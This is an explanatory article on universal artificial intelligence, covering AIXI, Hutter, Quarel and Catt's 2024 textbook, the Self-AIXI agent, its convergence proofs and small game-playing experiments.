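# Hutter, Quarel and Catt's 2024 textbook on universal AI, the Self-AIXI agent and the work that followed

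## AIXI and the 2024 textbook

Universal artificial intelligence is the mathematical theory of an agent that acts as well as possible in a world it does not know. Its central model is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter, now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced in 2000. No computer can run AIXI. It defines the best possible behaviour for an agent with unlimited computation, and researchers ask how close a real program can come. In *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, Quarel and Catt teach the theory from the beginning and bring it up to date. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them as AIXI does.

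### Agent, environment and reward

The theory describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. For a chess program, the action is a move, the observation is the opponent's reply, and the reward might be 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ contains all the actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy π gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment ν gives the probability of each percept after any history and action.

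Both rules may depend on the whole history. Most work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward) restricts the environment more, for example by assuming that the current state of the world is enough to predict the next one, or that the agent can recover from any mistake. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI's class of environments is much broader because it drops such assumptions.

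Rewards may go on for ever, and then their plain sum can be infinite. A discount function gives the reward at step $k$ a weight $\gamma_k$, with weights that add up to a finite number. With $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect from here on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

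Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The Q-value is the value the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ now and follows π afterwards.

$$Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a_t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{e_t}\nu(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t r_t+\Gamma_{t+1}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}a_te_t)\big]$$

The symbol $Q^*_\nu$ denotes the Q-value when the agent acts optimally from then on. An agent that knew ν would take the action with the highest $Q^*_\nu$.

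### From a prior to a plan

AIXI does not know ν, so it needs a way to learn. Hutter took one from Ray Solomonoff's general theory of prediction, published in 1964. Catt's 2022 doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, which contains an adapted draft of the textbook's opening chapter, illustrates the method with the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9. These could be the first digits of π, of the fraction 355/113, or of infinitely many other sequences. Solomonoff's method keeps every candidate that fits and gives the simpler ones more weight. The next digit, 2, fits both π and the fraction. The one after that is 6 for π and 9 for the fraction, so at least one of them then drops out.

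AIXI measures the simplicity of an environment ν by its Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. AIXI starts by giving each environment the weight $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidates contains every computable environment and some whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.

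The mixture environment ξ is the weighted average of them all:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability that ν returns those percepts when the agent takes those actions. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the environments that predicted them well:

$$w_\nu(h_{<t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

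Suppose there are only two candidates, a lever that always pays (weight 0.8) and a lever that pays half the time (weight 0.2). The mixture gives the first pull a 0.9 chance of paying. If it pays, the weight of the always-paying lever rises to 0.8/0.9, about 0.89. If it does not pay, that weight falls to zero and stays there.

This kind of learning is fast. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) state that if the true environment μ is computable, the expected squared differences between the predictions of ξ and those of μ, added up over all time, are at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 693, however long the agent runs. The theorem covers only predictions of what follows the actions the agent actually takes, a restriction that is important below.

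Now the agent has to choose. AIXI takes the action with the highest Q-value in ξ, assuming optimal action ever after, which *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) puts in one line:

$$\pi^*_\xi(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a} Q^*_\xi(h_{<t},a)$$

For an agent that looks ahead to a last step $m$ and counts all rewards equally, the line unfolds into

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m})$$

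This is expectimax planning, which takes a maximum wherever the agent chooses an action and an average wherever the environment produces a percept. These steps follow the order of time, so each action can depend on the percepts before it. The averages use ξ, so the plan also reflects what the agent would learn. An action that reveals which lever is in front of the agent scores well if that knowledge would increase later reward. AIXI therefore needs no separate curiosity bonus, as Genewein and colleagues explain, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

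AIXI has to plan over an enormous tree of possible futures. With 2 actions and 4 possible percepts, each step multiplies the number of futures by 8, so there are 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, after 10 steps and more than 10^18 after 20. These figures cover only planning and assume the agent already has ξ.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no policy earns a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with weights $w_\nu$. This follows from AIXI's definition as the policy that maximises value in ξ. Another policy may still earn more in a particular environment.

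Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is its value in ξ before anything has happened (ϵ is the empty history):

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M} w_\nu V^{\pi}_{\nu}(\epsilon)=V^{\pi}_{\xi}(\epsilon)$$

The Legg-Hutter intelligence measure scores a policy by the reward it earns across all environments, with simpler environments given more weight. AIXI gets the highest score if the agent and the measure use the same weighted mixture of environments, ξ.

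A stronger requirement is that the agent eventually does as well as one that knew the true environment from the start. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) called a policy self-optimizing if its average value converges to the optimal value in every environment of the class. He proved that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing if any policy is self-optimizing for that class.

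The class of all computable environments does not have this property. Suppose that in one environment, pressing the left button first brings reward 1 forever and pressing the right button first brings reward 0 forever, while in a second environment the buttons are swapped. Both environments have short programs, but no policy can do well in both because the first press determines all later rewards. The property does hold in narrower classes such as ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and no mistake makes any state permanently unreachable.

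### Why no computer can run AIXI

Computing ξ exactly requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. A program that has printed nothing so far may still print the correct output later, and no algorithm can determine in general whether it will. One can still approach ξ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can approach the actions of the original infinite-horizon AIXI by giving provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one. One obstacle is that no finite computation can show that two actions are exactly equal in value. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem. The other obstacle is that Hutter's original formula for value conditions on the environment never ending. A recursive definition of value removes that condition, and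 Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this definition is also the one that correctly maximises expected reward. With both changes, a program can approach the agent's actions in the limit, but there is no way to know how long that will take.

### What the textbook adds

Hutter's first book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), has 300 pages and eight chapters. The new one, published on 28 May 2024, has about 500 pages. Its authors say it is not a second edition. They call it a prequel, because it introduces the prerequisites much more gently, and a sequel, because it covers the following twenty years of research. Hutter and colleagues divide it into 16 chapters in six parts:

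| Part | Chapters | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction | 1–2 | Overview; background mathematics |
| Algorithmic prediction | 3–5 | Bayesian sequence prediction; context tree weighting and its variations |
| A family of universal agents | 6–10 | Agency; AIXI; optimality; other universal agents; several agents together |
| Approximating universal agents | 11–13 | AIXI-MDP; Monte Carlo AIXI; computational aspects |
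| Alternative approaches | 14 | Feature reinforcement learning |
| Safety and discussion | 15–16 | AGI safety; philosophy of AI |

The background chapter covers probability, information theory and computability so that a late undergraduate can follow the rest. The book also describes other universal agents, such as the knowledge-seeking agent, which, unlike AIXI, pursues information rather than reward. The multi-agent chapter covers environments where an agent meets others as capable as itself, and the grain of truth problem that arises there. In feature reinforcement learning, the agent learns to compress its long history into a small set of states and uses them to plan. Catt reports that one such agent performed comparably to the best-known approximation of AIXI in far less time.

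That approximation is MC-AIXI-CTW, by Veness and colleagues, and the book gives it a chapter of its own. Its learning half is context tree weighting (CTW), which predicts one bit at a time. Each CTW model is a binary tree that looks at the last few bits, more of them in some contexts than in others, and holds at each leaf an estimate of the chance that the next bit is 1. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones in a context, the estimate is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so three ones and a zero give 0.7. Averaging one by one over all trees of depth up to $D$ would take time of order $2^{2^D}$. CTW gets exactly the same average in time proportional to $D$, by working up from the leaves:

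$$P^{n}_w=\tfrac12\,P_{\mathrm{kt}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}_w\,P^{n1}_w$$

At each node $n$, the first term treats the node as a leaf and uses its own counts, while the second splits it into its two children. Larger trees automatically get less weight. The result is a computable substitute for ξ that has the same bias towards simplicity but covers a far smaller class of environments.

For planning, Veness and colleagues replaced the full expectimax tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and takes most of its samples from the actions that look best so far. They tested the agent on nine problems, including small mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. It matched or beat two rival learning algorithms in every comparison they ran. To play noughts and crosses near-optimally against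 an opponent who moved at random, it needed 500,000 steps of experience and 4.1 seconds of search per move. In Pac-Man it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simple one-step method, most scores hardly changed. The exception was a game in which the agent has to listen for a tiger while sitting, then stand up, then open a door. Average reward in that game fell from 3.97 to −0.97. They attribute the small effect of deep planning on the other scores to their modest set of problems. They also report that the agent does badly where no tree of bounded depth predicts well, as with images or sound, and that its lookahead is too short to make it explore on its own, so it needs some random actions.

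### How much depends on the prior

The main substantive change between the two books is in what can be claimed for AIXI. In 2005 Hutter saw strong arguments that AIXI "behaves optimally in any computable environment." Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI does not converge to optimal action in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then showed how much AIXI's behavior depends on the universal Turing machine used to define program length.

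For pure prediction, the choice of universal Turing machine matters little, because changing it alters the bound on errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. Its prior determines which actions it tries, and therefore which evidence it sees.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. Pick any computable policy π, however silly. Build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, and that pays 0 for ever after the first departure. Then mix the two:

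$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Every computable environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is a valid universal mixture. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts, so what it observes never shifts weight between them. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that departing from π means zero reward forever, so it values departing at less than 0.01. AIXI therefore follows π for as long as ξ gives π a value above 0.01. If π predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and earns reward only for those bits, AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing.

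The problem also affects the notions of optimality. An AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum of Legg-Hutter intelligence measured on another, and an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy, some environments reward it and punish its rivals.

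Requiring a "natural" machine, say one that can imitate a standard reference machine with a short extra program, would not exclude every machine that seems contrived. The dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to do that, and the choice of reference machine is also arbitrary. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Forced exploration helps, and an agent called BayesExp converges to optimal value on average over time whichever machine is used, but to do so it must take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

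AIXI is still guaranteed to learn to predict the results of its own actions, and Bayes-optimal agents still converge to optimal behaviour in ergodic Markov decision processes if their effective horizon grows without bound. The negative conclusion still stands for the general case. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general.

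The textbook is therefore more cautious about convergence than its predecessor, though some of the earlier confidence remains. In his draft chapter, Catt reports that several of AIXI's desirable properties are either trivial or highly dependent on the prior. He also writes that AIXI eventually acts as well as the optimal agent for any environment in its class, which is too strong and conflicts with the result by Orseau that he cites soon afterwards. The published abstract still describes AIXI as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments," which is safest to read as a claim of Bayes-optimality.

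The book is much easier to read than the first one, though some definitions are slightly less detailed. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, recommends it to anyone who wonders whether superintelligence can be defined and studied mathematically. Genewein and colleagues refer readers to it for a full treatment. Neither is an outside opinion, since Legg devised the intelligence measure with Hutter, and Hutter and Legg both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which takes an economics-style approach, is less favorable. It welcomes the idea of tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a foundation for measuring it. The book is becoming a common text among researchers already in the field. In *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*,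 Cole Wyeth announced that Boumediene Hamzi planned to run a reading group on it.

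## How Self-AIXI chooses an action

An agent that plans the way AIXI does must plan again after every percept, discarding most of the computation behind its last action. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from DeepMind, reuse some of that computation. Both run a tree search before each move and train a neural network to predict which moves the search will prefer. The network's predictions then guide the next search. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) describe such programs as predicting their own improvements. They argue that the method has succeeded on heuristic grounds, with little theory of when it leads to optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI is their attempt to supply that theory. It relies on self-prediction as heavily as possible, in a setting general enough to compare it with AIXI.

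Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) had already shown, in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, that AlphaZero's search approximately solves a known kind of optimisation problem, in which a program improves its policy but is penalised for moving far from the old one. This explains what a single search computes, but not whether repeating the cycle leads to optimal behaviour in an unknown world. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), even a single search is not guaranteed to improve the policy when AlphaZero simulates only a few futures per move, and a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, changes how the search selects moves to provide that guarantee.

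### One time step

Self-AIXI keeps two mixtures. One is the mixture environment ξ, which AIXI also uses. The other is the mixture policy ζ, a weighted average over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that the agent might itself be following. After a history $h$, it gives an action $a$ the probability

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\pi(a\mid h)\,\omega(\pi\mid h)$$

The weight $\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})$ is the agent's current degree of belief that π describes its own behaviour. A time step then goes like this:

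1. The agent updates ξ on the latest percept, as AIXI does.
2. It updates ζ on its own latest action by the same rule, giving more weight to the policies that predicted that action:
$$\omega(\pi\mid h_{1:t})=\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})}{\zeta(a_t\mid h_{<t})}$$
3. For each action now available, it computes the Q-value $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$, in which ξ produces the percepts and ζ chooses all the later actions.
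4. It takes the action with the highest Q-value.

In one line, the agent is

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_{a}Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

AIXI's rule is the same except that it has $Q^*_\xi$ in place of $Q^\zeta_\xi$. The difference is easier to see with the rule written out for an agent that looks ahead to a last step $m$ and counts all rewards equally:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\sum_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\sum_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}[r_t+\cdots+r_m]\;\xi(e_{t:m}\mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m})\;\zeta(a_{t+1:m}\mid h_{<t}a_t\,\|\,e_{t:m-1})$$

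AIXI takes a maximum at every future action, while Self-AIXI takes a maximum only over the present action and averages over later actions, using ζ's predictions as weights. Its average over futures still has as many terms as AIXI's.

Self-AIXI's action values should be easier to approximate than AIXI's. An agent with computable versions of ζ and ξ can sample futures by alternately drawing actions from ζ and percepts from ξ, then average the total rewards. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the standard error with 10,000 independent samples is at most 0.005, however long the futures are. Nested maximums are harder to estimate because each one tends to select a branch whose value was overestimated through sampling noise. Catt and colleagues similarly note that the value of the policy an agent is already following is typically easier to estimate than the value of the optimal policy. Self-AIXI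 still needs a model of the world to make these estimates, so *A Model-Free Universal AI* classes it as a model-based agent that does not plan.

Self-AIXI maximises over only one action, but it counts all later rewards. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes this kind of one-step planning from planning with a horizon of one, which would count only the next reward. Self-AIXI also need not assume that it will go on acting as it does now. ζ learns from the actions that step 4 produces, so a rich enough ζ can learn this pattern of improvement and predict that it will continue. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains every computable policy, ζ is a Solomonoff predictor applied to the agent's own actions, and Catt and colleagues expect it to be powerful enough to represent the whole process of evaluation and improvement.

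### A two-step example

Suppose an agent plays rounds of two steps and counts only the reward in the current round. In the first step it chooses L or R. If it chooses L, it gets a reward of 0.4, then nothing in the second step, whatever it does. If it chooses R, it gets 0 at first, then 1 if it chooses R again. The agent already knows these rules, so ξ is correct from the start.

AIXI compares 0.4 for L with 1 for R, since it assumes that it will act optimally at the second step. It picks R.

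Self-AIXI has to predict its second action. Suppose that $\mathcal{P}$ contains two policies, which differ only in how often they choose R the second time:

| Policy | Probability of the second R | Weight at the start | Weight after one round of R, R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows through | 0.9 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Gives up | 0.1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

At the start R is worth ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.30, so Self-AIXI picks L. It is wrong about its own behavior, because if it reached the second step after R, it would compare a reward of 1 with a reward of 0 and choose R every time. But as long as it picks L, it never reaches that step, so its actions provide no evidence about what it would do there. The weights stay at ¼ and ¾, and it keeps picking L.

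Now suppose something makes the agent explore and play R, R for one round. The second R was nine times as likely under the first policy as under the second, so the weights swap. R is now worth ¾ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.1 = 0.70, and Self-AIXI switches to R. Another such round raises the value to about 0.87. The value can never exceed 0.9, because neither policy in the class plays the second R with a higher probability than that.

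Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a similar case called "sink or swim". An agent wants to reach another island and swims very well, but would much rather stay put than drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that is unsure whether it would swim or let itself sink may never jump, and so may never find out which it would do.

An agent is sometimes right to distrust its future self, though. In another of Wyeth's cases, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions and does not predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out of them.

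### Should the agent learn from the action it is considering?

In the example the two policies treated the first action alike, so considering R told the agent nothing about which policy it was following. Usually an action does carry such information, and here the original paper contains an error. Its equation 3 gives the Q-value as

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a_t)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal P}\omega(\pi\mid h_{<t})\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w(\nu\mid h_{<t})\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t},a_t)$$

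In a footnote to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out that the policy weights are wrong because they should already include the update on $a_t$, the action under consideration. They write that equation 3 is probably not the intended definition. Hutter is an author of both papers.

This difference can change which action the agent picks. Keep the weights of 1/4 and 3/4, but suppose the policy that follows through chooses the *first* R with probability 0.8, while the policy that gives up chooses it with probability 0.2. Equation 3 doesn't use these probabilities, so R is still worth 0.30 and the agent picks L. With the update, the weights after R are proportional to 1/4 × 0.8 and 3/4 × 0.2, or 4/7 and 3/7. R is then worth about 0.56, so the agent picks R.

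In the same example, equation 3 conflicts with the rest of the theory. The expected reward from following ζ, averaged over the two policies, is 0.455. Step 4 is meant to improve on ζ, so the best action should be worth at least that much. The best action is worth 0.56 with the update, but with equation 3 it is L, which is worth only 0.4. The convergence proof in the original paper relies on the best action being worth at least as much as following ζ, so it needs the corrected version. Equation 3 also makes the agent value R at 0.30 just before choosing it and at 0.56 just after, even though no percept has arrived in between.

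Wyeth and colleagues relate the two versions to an old dispute in decision theory. Causal decision theory treats an action as an intervention from outside. Choosing R does not change what kind of agent one is, so the weights on the policies stay the same. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the agent, so an agent that learns it has chosen R should conclude that it is probably the kind that follows through. Equation 3 would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist, and the corrected definition makes it an evidential one. Wyeth finds the original paper inconsistent on this point but thinks the evidential version was intended.

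The evidential version does not always favour the better action. Suppose the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are swapped, so that the policy that gives up usually starts with R. The update then lowers the value of R from 0.30 to about 0.16. The agent has even less reason to try R, although it would still follow through if it did.

This evidence also concerns only the agent's own behaviour, because Self-AIXI updates ζ on actions and ξ on percepts separately. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If Self-AIXI plays this game against an exact copy of itself, considering cooperation changes its prediction of its own later moves. It doesn't make the agent more confident that the copy will cooperate, because the copy is part of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the two mixtures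 with a single mixture over whole universes, including the agent, so an action can also be evidence about other agents.

### Comparison with MuZero

MuZero learns a model of its game, as Self-AIXI learns ξ, and trains a network to predict its own moves, as Self-AIXI trains ζ. The biggest difference is that MuZero runs a search before each move and trains its network to match the results, whereas Self-AIXI does a single maximisation and trains ζ only on its result. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), MuZero simulated 800 futures per search in board games and 50 in Atari video games.

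*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an intuition for how such a small improvement at each step can add up to long-range planning. It considers agents that plan $k$ steps ahead and use their self-model to value everything after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict $k$-step planning, planning another $k$ steps on top of it amounts to planning $2k$ steps ahead, and so on indefinitely. Self-AIXI is similar to the case $k=1$. In the two-step example, the agent has to learn that it makes the right choice at the second step before it can make the right choice at the first, but it may never reach the second step to learn this.

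MuZero's results partly support the idea that a program can learn to do without search. In Atari, the trained program still played well with a single simulation per move, when it chose moves from its policy network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had absorbed the benefits of search. But the network had been trained with 50 simulations per move, and extra search still helped much more in Go than in Atari. In training on the game Ms. Pac-Man, six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions, were enough for MuZero to learn an effective policy, but more simulations produced a much better one. In practice, then, larger improvements at each step seem to be worth the extra computation, which is a reason to doubt that one-step maximisation would train a real system efficiently.

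In a table of methods, Catt and colleagues mark Self-AIXI as Bayes-optimal but impractical, and MuZero as practical but not Bayes-optimal. The "Bayes-optimal" label can only describe Self-AIXI's behavior in the long run, and it depends on the convergence proof. In the first round of the two-step example, Self-AIXI accepts 0.4 even though it could get 1 according to its own model of the world.

### The experiment

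Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment, described in an appendix. They started from MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation of AIXI that plans by Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulated future in that search begins inside the tree of moves the program has already examined. When it leaves the tree, the program chooses the remaining moves by a simple rule, a stage called the rollout. The original agent (MC-AIXI in the table below) chooses these moves at random. The new one, MC-Self-AIXI, takes them from a second context tree weighting model, which learns to predict the agent's own actions.

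The two agents played five small games with 500 simulations per step. They included Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it. Each agent had one run of 10,000 steps per game, fewer than in the original work on MC-AIXI-CTW, because Catt and colleagues wanted to see how fast the agents improved. Both also took random actions with a probability that started near 0.2 and shrank by 0.1% per step, or about 200 random actions per run. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

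| Game | MC-AIXI (random rollouts) | MC-Self-AIXI (self-model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

The self-model did much better in the last three games but made little difference in the first two. Catt and colleagues report that it came close to optimal performance in those three, and that MC-AIXI can also do so with more computation and data.

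The experiment's main limitation is that both agents still search. Self-AIXI as defined does not maximize over future actions, whereas MC-Self-AIXI searches for good future actions inside its tree and uses the self-model only beyond it. The experiment therefore tests whether a learned self-model guides tree search better than random moves do, not whether self-prediction can replace planning.

The evidence is thin even on the narrower question. The results come from a single run per game and have no error bars, so nobody can tell how much of a gap is luck. The differences in poker and rock-paper-scissors could easily be noise, and the three large gaps are suggestive but need repeating. The comparison also fixes the number of simulations rather than the computing time, and a rollout that uses a learned model at every move takes more computation than a random one. Catt and colleagues do not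 report running times.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* reports a better-controlled test of a related agent, AIQI, which predicts its future rewards directly, without search or a model of the environment. The paper plots reward against computing time for eight runs each of AIQI and MC-AIXI-CTW on three of the same games (poker, rock-paper-scissors and the grid). AIQI did better in all three when computing time was limited. It chose actions much faster, and its runs lasted 100,000 steps, compared with 10,000 for MC-AIXI-CTW. This is some evidence that an agent can do well in small games without planning, but AIQI lacks the environment model that Self-AIXI depends on. A direct test of Self-AIXI would sample whole futures from two learned models, one of the agent and one of the world, and maximise only over the first action.

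### Language models as the predictors

Catt and colleagues hope large language models could eventually make Self-AIXI's predictions. These models are very good at continuing sequences, but it is an open question how best to turn a good predictor into an agent that pursues goals. Self-AIXI is one possible answer, because it relies more on prediction and less on planning. A model that has learned to continue a history of actions and percepts could supply approximations of both ζ and ξ, and the agent would only have to compare the predicted rewards of its available actions.

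This would differ from common practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* says that developers usually train a language model to predict text, then use it as the starting point for a policy that they improve by reinforcement learning. They do not go on using it to predict how the agent and its surroundings will change. The paper also notes that such models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. A language model given a candidate action as part of the history will condition on it as evidence about what comes next, so a Self-AIXI built this way would probably be an evidential decision theorist by default.

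Catt and colleagues left practical versions of Self-AIXI to later work. They acknowledge that the agent's guarantees assume exact Bayesian mixtures and no longer hold if a black-box predictor replaces ζ.

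## Whether Self-AIXI converges to AIXI

Catt and colleagues published a proof in 2023 that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. The proof assumes that the agent's policy class contains the agent's own policy, and that the agent's shortfall from optimal is not much larger after actions it rarely takes. They did not establish either assumption. Later work has built a suitable policy class, but nobody has proved the assumption about rare actions. The best result so far avoids that assumption by making the agent act at random some of the time.

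### The 2023 proof

Catt and colleagues use geometric discounting, where each reward counts γ times as much as the one before it. They first show that ζ learns to predict the agent. Suppose the class $\mathcal P$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy $\pi_S$ with a starting weight of 0.01. Then ζ gives any sequence of the agent's actions at least 1% of the probability that $\pi_S$ gives it. A 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that ζ's predictions about the whole future approach the true probabilities, as long as the agent keeps following $\pi_S$. The proof measures the difference between two predictors by the total variation distance $D$, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event.

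Once ζ predicts the agent well, a single maximisation can gain little over following ζ:

$$0\le\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\le V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)\le D(\xi^{\pi_S},\xi^{\zeta}\mid h)$$

Here $\xi^{\pi}$ is the distribution over futures when π acts in ξ. The original paper equates $\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}$ with $V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}$, but they can differ because $\pi_S$ maximises again at every later step. The proof needs only the inequality, which holds because repeated maximisation cannot lower the value.

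Lemma 15 turns this one-step result into a long-run one. Let Δ(h) be the shortfall of ζ after history $h$, meaning the optimal value in ξ minus the value of ζ. The shortfall now is at most the one-step gain plus γ times the shortfall after the worst action. Suppose that the expected one-step gain is below β, and that the shortfall after the worst action is on average at most 1+α times the shortfall after the actions the agent really takes. Then the largest expected shortfall δ satisfies δ ≤ β + γ(1+α)δ, which gives

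$$\delta\le\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\alpha)}$$

With γ = 0.9, the bound is 10β for α = 0, about 18β for α = 0.05 and 100β for α = 0.1. There is no bound once α reaches 1/9. As ζ learns, β goes to zero, and so does ζ's shortfall. Self-AIXI does at least as well as ζ, so its shortfall goes to zero too.

Theorem 18, the paper's main result, states this for every environment μ in the class:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_S}_{\mu}\big[V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi_S}_{\xi}(h_{<t})\big]\to 0$$

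The theorem gives no useful bound on how fast Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. The proof converts an average under ξ into an average under μ by dividing by the prior weight of μ. If μ is an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this multiplies the bound by about 10^301.

Both values in Theorem 18 are also calculated under ξ, the agent's own model. To compare the rewards that Self-AIXI and AIXI would earn in the real environment, Catt and colleagues need the further assumption that ξ learns from Self-AIXI's histories to predict what would happen if AIXI took over.

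Theorem 22 is about the self-optimizing property, which AIXI has wherever some policy has it. For Self-AIXI, Catt and colleagues also assume that the value of ζ in ξ falls short of the self-optimizing policies' value by an amount that shrinks to zero. This is close to assuming the result, since Self-AIXI always does at least as well as ζ. They had not found interesting classes of environments and policies for which the assumption holds.

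### The agent's own policy and its rare actions

Putting $\pi_S$ into the policy class is difficult because adding a policy to $\mathcal P$ changes ζ and therefore the Q-values, which may change what the agent does. The added policy may then no longer be the agent's own. Catt and colleagues left the search for suitable classes to future work.

This is a version of the grain of truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993 for players of repeated games. Each player's prior must give some weight to the strategies the others actually use, which are best replies under their own priors. Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class of strategies that meets this condition. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma, and each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round or until its opponent betrays, and to betray from then on. Each player's best reply is then a strategy of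 the same kind. But this class suits only one game, which both players must know in advance.

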